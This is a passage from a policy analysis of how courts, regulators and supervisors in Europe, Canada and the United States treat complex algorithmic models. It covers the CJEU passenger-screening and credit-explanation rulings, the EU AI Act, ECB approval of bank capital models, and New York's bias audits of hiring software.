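Amsterdam, Rotterdam and the Swedish insurance agency used scores to choose whom to investigate, and officials made the decisions that followed. Because of the word "alone", paragraph 71 might not apply at all to a French agency that did the same. The agency would still have some duties under a 2016 law on digital government, which also covers algorithms that only help officials decide. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), by the Defender of Rights, France's public ombudsman, questions how much humans contribute to such "partially automated"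 decisions and what kind of explanation people receive.

The ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, has had few complaints about algorithms. It says people tend to complain about the outcome of a decision because they can't see that a computer was involved, how it worked or whether it was biased. A right to an explanation on request does little for someone who doesn't know an algorithm was used. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that agencies explain their algorithms well. It also means that judges get few chances to say how detailed an explanation has to be.

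### Machine learning and airline passengers

European police units screen air passengers by comparing passenger name records (PNR) with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". These records are the booking data that airlines hold, such as seat numbers, luggage and payment details. A passenger might meet the criteria by buying a ticket at the last moment, in cash, for a route popular with drug traffickers. An official has to review each match before passing it on. These reviews matter because the matches are often wrong. According to Biltgen, five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

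In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the EU directive on screening air passengers but restricted it heavily. The court held in paragraph 194 that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning AI systems (machine learning) "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, its criteria or their weights.

The sentence may describe all machine learning as self-modifying. In that case, the judges banned the whole technology from this task based on a mistaken view of how it works. Most fitted models, including boosted trees, stay the same until someone refits them. Alternatively, the sentence may cover only systems that do modify themselves, in which case the ban doesn't apply to a model that stays fixed after training.

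The CJEU's second reason, in paragraph 195, was opacity. It warned that with such technology it might be impossible to work out why a program had flagged a particular passenger. The official's review could then become pointless, and passengers might lose their right to an effective legal remedy, especially if they wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

Lawyers have disagreed about the scope of the ban since the day of the judgment. In his press release *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, read the judgment as a ban on using black-box machine learning to score passengers' risk. In *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, Thönnes (2022) argued that it excludes only systems that change their criteria without human involvement or are too opaque to allow an effective remedy. He thought this might cover most of the AI software then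 available, but warned that security agencies could get around the ban by choosing the right system.

Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, called the judgment a de facto ban on machine learning to the extent that the technology deprives people of an effective remedy. She replied to Thönnes that the right system would be hard to find. The judges had tied opacity to the agency's responsibility for its decisions, so making a model more transparent by technical means might not satisfy them. Part of her argument assumes that a screening system constantly takes in new data and updates its rules, which is not true of a frozen model.

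Others have not taken a firm side. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards found paragraph 194 ambiguous and thought it probably allows machine learning under very strict conditions. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), which Thönnes wrote with Niovi Vavoula, describes the exact scope as debatable. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not settle the question, because it never mentions machine learning (EU Fundamental Rights Agency, *CJEU Case C-817/19*). Biltgen, who sat on the case, repeated the disputed sentence almost word for word in his 2024 speech.

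The narrow reading fits paragraph 194 better, since the words about human intervention would be redundant if the judges had meant to exclude all machine learning. But paragraph 195 is a problem for a frozen model too, because freezing 500 trees does not make them easier to explain. The table shows how four versions of a score would probably fare. The French column is for a score that decides cases alone, and the other two are for a score that police use to screen passengers.

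| Version of the score | French decision | Passenger judgment, narrow reading | Passenger judgment, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points card that staff wrote | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Small decision tree, fitted to past cases and then frozen | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| 500 boosted trees, frozen | Unclear | Depends on whether officials can give reasons for a match | Excluded |
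| 500 boosted trees that refit nightly without approval | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The judgment restricts the systems police may adopt in future more than those they were using at the time. The judges understood the existing criteria to be rules written by people, and Advocate General Pitruzzella, the court's adviser in the case, had said that the screening did not involve self-learning systems. It can also be hard to find out whether a system uses machine learning. Kuşkonmaz describes how three researchers asked about the risk indicators in a planned EU system for screening visa-free travellers. Only the border agency Frontex replied, and it denied that the system was AI.

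### What the passenger judgment requires of readable rules

The CJEU requires more than readable rules. Police units must keep records of all their processing, including the human reviews. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not show them the criteria during the administrative procedure. A judge hearing a case must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. Under paragraph 180, the police units, data protection officers and supervisory authorities must also have the staff and equipment to carry out their reviews, which would be just as necessary if the criteria were simple.

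Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that human review can do everything the judges expect of it. The screening looks for very few people among hundreds of millions of passengers, so even accurate criteria produce mostly false matches. If 10 in every million passengers were serious offenders, and the criteria caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, officials would have to find those nine among about 1,000 innocent people for every million passengers screened. A readable rule with the same error rates would produce just as many false matches.

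Reviewers may also accept a match more readily when it fits their own stereotypes. Gerards similarly warns that when people write the criteria, their experience may lead them to stigmatising patterns too. She thinks records and access for courts and supervisors offer better protection than human intervention. Amsterdam's comparison found bias in both the model and the caseworkers, which gives her view some support.

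### Explaining a credit score

In another case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested a particularly high credit rating. The Austrian court handling the dispute thought this contradicted the refusal, and asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

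The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, says a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm alone would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

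The judgment therefore requires a good explanation but does not require a simple model. The judges also rejected a detailed description of every step because it would not be concise and intelligible enough. A lender could fail by sending a customer a long but simple formula without comment, while a lender that used boosted trees could pass if it explained the result accurately and clearly.

The suggestion to tell customers how different data would have changed their scores suits complex models well, because a lender can change a fact about a customer and run the model again. The new result shows the customer what her score would have been, which SHAP values do not. A supervisor could check that score with black-box access alone, provided that the outputs came from the model in use.

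These explanations have limits too. In a model with hundreds of inputs, there may be no single change that would have reversed the decision, and a lender can choose to report the changes that make it look reasonable. The judgment, as quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires the company to describe what it "actually applied", which should at least rule out explanations that misdescribe the model. Many of the LIME explanations in the American credit tests might fail this requirement.

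The CJEU also ruled that companies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming trade secrecy. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The French approach is stricter, because an agency that cannot disclose how its algorithm works may not use it as the sole basis for a decision.

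In an earlier case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores, while banks made the decisions. If the judges had accepted this, the agency would not have had to explain its scores, and the bank would have been unable to explain them. In 2023 they held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it to grant or refuse a loan, Biltgen explains. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits score that officials nearly always follow, but not easily to one that only prompts a genuine investigation.

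### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, deals with the design of systems as well as with individual decisions. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits, that employers use to select staff, and that banks and insurers use to assess customers. The duties most relevant to complexity are these:

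| Duty | Who must comply | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developer | Design the system, and write instructions for it, so that the organisation using it can interpret its outputs |
| Logging | Developer and user organisation | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the records for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Developer and user organisation | Let competent people understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it |
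| Explanation | User organisation | Tell an affected person, on request, what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

None of these duties limits a model's complexity. A developer must make outputs interpretable enough for their purpose, but the Act does not specify whether a SHAP chart would meet this requirement. Supervisors can obtain the documentation and the training data. They can also demand the source code if other tests have not shown whether the system complies.

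The Act is also less strict than the French decision about systems that keep learning after they enter use. A system does not need a new assessment each time it changes if the developer specified in advance how it may change and the original assessment covered those changes. Refitting a model every night could therefore be lawful under the Act, but a French agency would also have to control and validate the changes before letting the model decide cases alone.

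The Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a hand-written points card is exempt from the high-risk duties. This exemption may encourage some agencies to use such cards, but their rules can also discriminate, as the Dutch committee on welfare profiling warned.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Courts have therefore not yet had to decide how much an organisation must understand about a high-risk model's outputs, and it is too early to know whether the Act will lead developers to build simpler models.

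### Canada's points for opacity

Canada's federal government discourages opaque models but does not ban them. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions. The department must state whether the algorithmic process will be difficult to interpret or explain and whether the algorithm is a trade secret, and a yes to either adds points to the score. Complexity and secrecy therefore count as separate risks, although the European rulings often discuss them together.

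The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. Outside experts must review any system at level II or above. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending. People are also entitled to more explanation at higher levels.

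Suppose a system would score 49% with a readable model and 51% with an opaque one. The opaque model would move it from level II to level III, so the department could no longer let it decide cases alone. The department would then have to judge whether the opaque model's extra accuracy is worth the cost of paying staff to make each decision. A system that already scores 60% would stay at level III with two more points, so the same requirements would apply.

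Departments can also offset the points with precautions such as consultation and testing for bias. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the assessment reduces the system's risk score by 15%. A system with a score of 58% would drop to 49.3% and return to level II. A department can therefore make up for opacity with precautions that don't make the model easier to understand.

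The extra points for opacity are probably too few to change many decisions, because only one of dozens of questions concerns it, and departments answer the questions themselves. The approach does allow for cases where a complex model is much more accurate. But a department that accepts the extra points must still give people a meaningful explanation of any refusal.

### Can an agency give reasons for a black box?

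In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made the best-known case that administrative law can accommodate black-box models. They argued that an agency keeps its authority when it uses one, because officials still decide what the model should predict and what to do with the results. American courts judge a procedure's fairness partly by its risk of error, so an accurate algorithm may compare well with overworked officials.

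Their later article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), distinguishes letting the public see what government does from giving reasons for it. Coglianese and Lehr argued that an agency could give adequate reasons without tracing every calculation. It could state the model's purpose, describe the data, publish tests of its accuracy and show that it had applied the model correctly. American courts do not usually expect agencies to disclose everything and often defer to them on technical questions.

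The argument that superior accuracy justifies a black box is strongest when an agency has good evidence that its model works and that no readable model works as well. Few of the agencies in the Dutch and Swedish cases had such evidence. An agency that makes this argument should first have to show that it has tried a readable alternative.

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Madalina Busuioc, a scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a process in which an official gives an overseer information, explains and justifies what they did, and may then face consequences. An opaque model disrupts each part because the overseer lacks information, the official cannot explain the output, and it is hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake. Private vendors' secrecy makes these problems worse. Busuioc also doubts that officials can correct outputs they don't understand,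 and she favours interpretable models when the stakes are high.

Busuioc's objection about secrecy does not apply to a complex model that the agency owns and publishes. Her point about justification is harder to answer, because a model's average accuracy is weak evidence that a decision was right for one person. Coglianese and Lehr could reply that officials' reasons are often incomplete or invented afterwards. But a claimant can at least ask an official to reconsider a particular fact, and an appeal body can check whether the stated reason was lawful.

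The two sides differ mainly over what an agency has to justify. If it must justify its choice of system, clear objectives, suitable data and good test results may be enough, however complex the model is. French law and the GDPR also require an explanation of the individual decision. If an agency refuses a claimant because it wrongly believes she moved house, she can use that explanation to correct the mistake. An error rate of 10% would show her only that such mistakes happen.

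## Bank and insurance supervisors as gatekeepers of model choice

Courts seldom examine how a particular model works, but some bank and insurance supervisors do so before a firm may use it. A supervisor who cannot check a model can withhold approval, so a shortage of audit capacity should be most likely to limit complexity here.

European banks use few complex models for the calculations that need approval. A rule might forbid such models, or banks might avoid them because they expect approval to be slow, expensive or uncertain. Complex models might also save so little money that banks would keep using simple ones even without supervision.

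### How a bank gets a capital model approved

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. It can calculate how much capital it needs from standard percentages for each type of loan or, with permission, from its own models. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether the largest banks may use their own models.

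For a mortgage, the bank estimates the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year ($PD$) and the share of the loan it would then lose ($LGD$). A formula in EU law turns these estimates into $K$, the capital the bank needs per euro lent:

$$K = LGD\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD)+\sqrt{0.15}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{0.85}}\right)-PD\right]$$

$\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The first term in the square brackets is the share of borrowers who would default in a once-in-a-thousand-years crisis, and the formula subtracts the share who default in an average year.

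Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion in mortgages, would lose 20% of each loan that defaults, and uses a crude model that gives every borrower a 2% chance of default. The bank needs €312.7 million of capital. A better model gives half the borrowers a 1% chance and the other half a 3% chance. The average risk is the same, but the requirement falls to €299.4 million because required capital rises less steeply at higher risks. The better model therefore frees €13.3 million of capital, provided the ECB accepts it.

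Approval has several stages:

1. The bank's validators, who must be separate from the model's developers, test the model.
2. The bank applies to the ECB, whose supervisors may investigate the model on site.
3. The supervisors draft a decision and the Supervisory Board endorses it. According to the ECB, the Governing Council then adopts it unless members object.

Banks also need permission for "material" changes to a model they already use. Until recently, a bank had to maintain both the old and new models while it waited for permission. In a press release, the ECB (2026) reports 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, more than 90% of which followed requests from banks.

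In a survey of nine firms for Grant Thornton's *Fewer rules, higher expectations*, 78% of those with approved capital models had needed more than 18 months to get from development to approval. The survey was tiny and British, and it did not separate simple models from complex ones. As a rough guide to the cost of such a wait, if shareholders' money costs the bank in the example 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing, waiting 18 months for the €13.3 million saving costs about €1.6 million, on top of the expense of running two models.

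Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to use a changed model soon after it submits a complete application, if its own control staff credibly confirm that the model meets the rules. But until the ECB investigates, the new model can reduce the bank's risk weights, and so its capital requirement, by no more than 2%. The bank in the example would save €6.3 million at once and the other €7 million only after an investigation. In sensitive cases the ECB can still make a bank wait for the investigation before it uses the model.

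These changes apply to simple models too. The ECB says they will free supervisors to concentrate on riskier models, such as those whose results differ sharply from other banks'. This suggests that its investigators' time is scarce, but not that complex models take up more of it.

### What the ECB asks of a complex model

In July 2025, after banks asked for clarification, the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, which sets out how the ECB understands the law. In the June 2026 version, the ECB (2026) counts a technique as machine learning if it is highly complex and hard to explain, and typically has many parameters or captures strongly non-linear patterns. Linear and logistic regressions do not count, but boosted trees clearly do. An explainable boosting machine is a borderline case because it is non-linear but readable.

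A bank has to justify its model's complexity by weighing it against the improvement in performance and any other benefits, such as more efficient decisions. The more inputs a model has, the more justification it needs. The ECB does not specify in its guide how large the improvement must be. A bank whose boosted trees beat an explainable boosting machine by as little as XGBoost did on the Swiss unemployment data could not tell whether that was enough.

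The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks across the EU, gives similar advice. Its *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), on banks' internal ratings-based (IRB) capital models, recommends avoiding complexity unless it significantly improves predictions. It advises against adding inputs that carry little information, and against using text and other unstructured data if conventional data predict about as well.

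A complex model also means more work for the bank's staff:

| Task | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a traditional model with it | Needs approval if the change is material | Generally counts as material, so needs approval |
| Validation | At least once a year | Possibly more often, with a yearly review of the explanation tools |
| Internal audit | Regular review | An in-depth review in the annual plan if the model is highly complex or updates itself |
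| Records | Enough for outsiders to understand and reproduce the ratings | Also enough to rebuild the model, including the random seeds |
| Overriding a rating | Staff document their reasons | Staff also consult explanation tools first |

Developers, validators, auditors, users, senior managers and board members must all know enough about machine learning to do their jobs. If staff override a model's ratings very often, the ECB treats this as a sign that the model may be badly designed or too complex.

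EU law also requires a capital model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". When the link between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation tools that show how much each input matters overall and for each rating. The explanations must be accurate, robust and useful enough for staff to act on. The American credit tests suggest that some tools would meet this standard much better than others, so the required yearly review of the tools is sensible.

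Banks may use models that update themselves, but they must explain why they need them and stop any material change from taking effect automatically. They can't avoid approval by dividing a large change into small ones. The EBA expects updates to be infrequent because credit risk should not change quickly. It allows self-updating "challenger" models, which banks use only to check the approved model.

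### How many banks use machine learning for capital

The EBA reports that most banks use some form of regression in their capital models and that only a few use decision trees, random forests or other machine learning, though it gives no percentage for machine learning. In a survey of methods for capital models, Hurlin and Pérignon also describe machine learning as rare in regulatory uses, including stress tests and accounting for expected losses.

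Banks use machine learning more often for other purposes. The European Banking Authority found that they mainly used it to detect fraud and money laundering, group customers and transactions, and monitor payments. In credit risk, they used it mostly to decide whom to lend to.

The EBA's account of banks' reasons is based on a consultation that drew 14 responses, eight of them from associations. Many respondents described plans rather than experience. Banks that used machine learning in calculating capital requirements mostly used it to rank borrowers by risk or to select inputs for a conventional model. A few said they used it to value property, but supervisors in several countries suspected this use was more common than the responses indicated.

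The EBA reports that 40% of respondents used Shapley values to explain their models, but 40% of the 14 respondents would be 5.6. The shares it gives for different methods (40%, 28%, 20% and 8%) would fit 25 answers, so they are probably shares of all the methods respondents mentioned. They do not show how common the use of Shapley values is among European banks.

At least one large bank, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk, according to *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

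### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders don't need a supervisor's approval for each credit score, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the reasons lenders give rejected applicants to be specific. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

The duty to give rejected applicants reasons could rule out a model whose owner cannot work out why it rejected someone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also held lenders responsible for the notices containing those reasons when another company had supplied the model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes. Lenders therefore needed their vendors to provide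 usable explanations.

The CFPB followed this with *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), on its sample form for rejection notices. Lenders could not just tick the closest of the common reasons listed on the form. If a model had rejected someone because of where she shopped, for example, it would have been wrong to tick a box about insufficient income.

On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because Congress put that duty in the Act, but they have less official help in judging when a model is too complex for them to explain.

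Neither the Act nor the 2022 circular limited the number of inputs or trees in a model. A lender that uses boosted trees can comply if its explanations identify the real reasons for its decisions. In the American credit tests, the best SHAP explanations were much more likely to do this than LIME.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also weakened a check that works equally well on simple and complex models. In 2026 it removed the "disparate impact" standard from Regulation B, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) describes. That standard let officials challenge a lending policy that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group.

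### What replaced America's model-risk guidance

For fifteen years, American bank supervisors relied on guidance from 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. Under it, they expected banks to document their models, have independent staff validate them, and let model users question the assumptions. If a bank could not fully inspect a vendor's model, it could rely more on testing how outputs changed with inputs and on comparing the model with others.

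On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the earlier guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards or detailed requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

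Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out that the new guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore applies to a large bank's boosted-tree credit score but not to a far more complex language model that reads applicants' letters. General risk-management rules still apply to both.

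Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that the agencies also withdrew, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scores and a handbook for bank examiners. The handbook's 2021 edition dealt directly with AI and called for a judgement on whether models that were hard to evaluate were explainable enough for their purpose.

American banks thus face fewer written demands than European banks do for capital models, so supervisors' guidance alone is unlikely to keep them from using complex models. Examiners can still object to a particular model.

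### Reviews of insurance prices

American states regulate insurance, and many require insurers to file the models behind their car and home insurance prices. Regulators can ask for more information or object to the filing, and in some states insurers must wait for approval before charging the new prices. The regulators' national association, the NAIC, offers guidance and technical help.

The NAIC's original guidance on predictive models focused on generalised linear models, which add up weighted inputs. *Random Forest Models*, a presentation by Kloese (2021), an actuary at the NAIC, called these the industry standard. But some companies were already filing models made of curves, models made of collections of decision trees, and neural networks that mostly scored images. The lack of specific guidance had not stopped insurers from filing these complex models or the NAIC's reviewers from handling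 them.

In 2022 the NAIC adopted *Appendix B-Trees* (NAIC, 2022), a checklist for models made of decision trees that covers both random forests and boosted trees. The checklist is long, but regulators need not ask for every item in every filing. A checklist for models made of curves followed in 2023, according to an NAIC (2024) presentation.

The checklists divide information into four levels. Regulators need Level 1 to start a review and Level 2 for all but the most basic models. They ask for Level 3 if they have concerns and Level 4 if the earlier answers have not resolved them. Insurers with complex models therefore have to supply more from the start, but the most burdensome requests depend on what the reviewers find. Reviewers could ask more questions about a simple model with an odd result than about a well-documented set of boosted trees.

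The association also helps states that lack specialists. A state can ask the association's staff for a technical review, and regulators can share information through a confidential database of models. This could save each of the fifty states from hiring its own experts in boosted trees. The states still make the decisions, according to the NAIC (2025) manual. The association's staff do not recommend approval or rejection, and they do not test whether a model harms particular groups.

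A longer checklist makes complex models more expensive to file, but it is not evidence that regulators reject them more often. To find out, researchers would have to compare approval times, objections and withdrawals for otherwise similar linear and tree-based filings.

### How supervisors see the trade-off

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from five countries and found that few of the documents mentioned explainability. The documents implied a need for it, though, by requiring directors to understand models and validators to judge whether the models were sound. Most also called for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity counts towards a model's risk, so banks face stricter demands for explanation on models that are harder to explain.

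Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that complex models may predict better and worry that banning such models would stop banks from managing risk well. They propose requiring developers to show how much a complex model improves on a simpler one in a variety of scenarios. A supervisor could then let a bank use a model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanations if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.

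The bank would need other safeguards in return. It might have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, and install a mechanism that automatically stops the model in extreme conditions. Most of these measures work without anyone understanding the whole calculation, but they are less useful for rare events. A bank can quickly see that its fraud model has stopped working, but it may not discover that a capital model is wrong until a recession.

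For capital models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest limiting the damage an error could do. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan or impose a stricter "output floor". The latest international rules already include such a floor, under which a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. If the standard figure is €100 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion, even if its models produce a lower figure. A hypothetical floor of 85% for complex models would further limit the effect of errors, but it would also give banks less reason to build good models.

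The requirement for intuitive results is harder to reconcile with accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from Dutch regulators that AI sometimes produces unintuitive estimates that are better than those of traditional models. But an unintuitive result can also be a mistake, as with the spikes in the Swiss income curve. A sensible supervisor would treat an unintuitive result as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of a fault.

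Supervisors' skills also limit oversight. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say staff need training to assess the explanations that firms submit, and that even readable models can be hard to understand. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. In these cases, a vendor's secrecy may matter as much as the model's complexity.

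### Why banks avoid complex models

None of these European or American rules bans complex models outright, and Intesa Sanpaolo's use of machine learning shows that a euro-area bank can meet the requirements for capital. The closest to a ban that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe is a rule in the United Arab Emirates that a bank must treat a vendor's model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. A bank could still use a complex model under this rule if it understood the model, though it could not use even a simple one that the vendor kept secret.

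The evidence that banks expect trouble is stronger. The EBA attributes the limited use of machine learning to calculate capital requirements partly to doubts about whether it can satisfy the rules. Respondents also mentioned the difficulty of validating complex models and finding specialists, though a few saw no particular problem. However, banks that want clearer or looser rules have an interest in stressing how uncertain the current ones are. The shortage they described was also mainly of their own staff, so it shows that audit capacity inside banks matters but provides little evidence about whether supervisors have too few experts.

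Banks' greater use of machine learning in lending also suggests that it offers some benefit in credit risk, since they would otherwise have no reason to use it there. Lending models generally need no advance approval from the ECB, so the approval process may explain part of the difference.

Supervision probably doesn't fully explain why banks use different models for lending and for calculating capital, because the two tasks have different requirements. A lender gains directly from spotting a few more people who will default. To calculate capital, a bank must also estimate default rates over many years, and one respondent told the EBA that new sources of data often don't go back that far. The EBA also considered complex techniques unnecessary for estimating those rates.

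The potential gains vary widely too. *On the risk-adjusted performance of machine learning models in credit default prediction* reviews earlier research and finds improvements in prediction of up to 20%, but they did not rise steadily with complexity. A bank with a good conventional model may gain very little. Suppose the bank in the mortgage example already separates borrowers with a 1% chance of default from those with a 3% chance, and boosted trees would sharpen these estimates to 0.9% and 3.1%. Its requirement would fall by only €3 million. At the same 8 percentage points, that is worth about €240,000 a year, and a couple of extra validators could easily cost that much.

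For such a bank, the decision depends on both the extra work and the small gain. With a larger portfolio or a worse existing model, the same bank might think the work worthwhile. In *Machine learning in credit risk*, written for the Bank of Spain, Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022) tried to weigh gains in prediction against a "supervisory cost" made up of as many as 13 factors. They measured it with scores that depend on how a bank uses the model and how much risk the supervisor will tolerate, so the results do not show how long a review takes.

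The evidence on capital models therefore fits deterrence and weak incentives better than prohibition, but it can't distinguish between the first two. The ECB's new procedure, which lets banks adopt a changed model sooner, may help. If large numbers of banks now apply to use machine learning, delay was probably holding many of them back. If they don't, more likely explanations would be the remaining paperwork, the cap on early capital savings or a lack of benefit.

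## What holds auditors back, and the access and records that help

A bank supervisor can demand a model's documentation and withhold approval if it is inadequate. Most auditors have less power and depend on what an agency, employer or software vendor agrees to give them. They complain more about missing data, poor records and vague rules than about complexity, but that is partly because few of them have to explain how a model works.

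### What auditors say gets in their way

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission yearly "bias audits" of some hiring software. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with this law. They found that the audits were technically straightforward but that auditors struggled to get the data. The law puts duties on employers but not on the vendors that build the software, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and their non-disclosure agreements with employers also hindered access.

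Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, so they wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. One had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. The city also gave little guidance on which applicants to include, and one auditor said that a dishonest firm could easily pick records that produced excellent results. Auditors disagreed about who could do the work, and some employers counted another of their own departments as an independent auditor.

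In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe similar difficulties with data and metrics at their audit firm, Eticas.ai. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), compliance audits of algorithms lack standard practices in general, not only in hiring.

Complexity hardly comes up in the New York interviews, but the city's law requires only statistics about results, so the interviews are weak evidence about audits meant to explain why a model made a decision. Verma and colleagues' literature review does list complexity as an obstacle. It also reports that developers often see documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. The review doesn't count how often each obstacle stops an audit, so it can't show which matters most.

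Auditors of simple models face many of the same obstacles. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a profile with three inputs (type of education, age and distance from the parents' home) to choose which students' grants to check. Anyone could read the profile, but auditors needed outside statistics on students' origins to measure its effect on students from migrant families. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which describes the audit, lists restricted data access, disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor and uncertainty about fairness metrics as frequent problems in the field.

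### What New York's audits measure

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares the sexes, ethnic groups and combinations of the two by calculating an impact ratio for each group:

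$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

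The auditor needs each applicant's group and result to calculate the ratio, but doesn't need to see inside the model. Cen and Alur point out that, under the city's rules, auditors decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law for using metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

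Groves and colleagues note that the law also exempts simple models whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose those weights to discriminate. An employer could therefore replace an audited machine-learning model with an unaudited scorecard.

### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits under the law and found 116, in 44 reports, up to November 2024. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated what would happen if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If $s$ people are selected out of $a$ known members of the group, and $x$ applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

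$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants were of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1. With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

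Some audits used artificial "test data", which the law allows if there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the scores at random, so readers could learn nothing about the tool from the results. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit.

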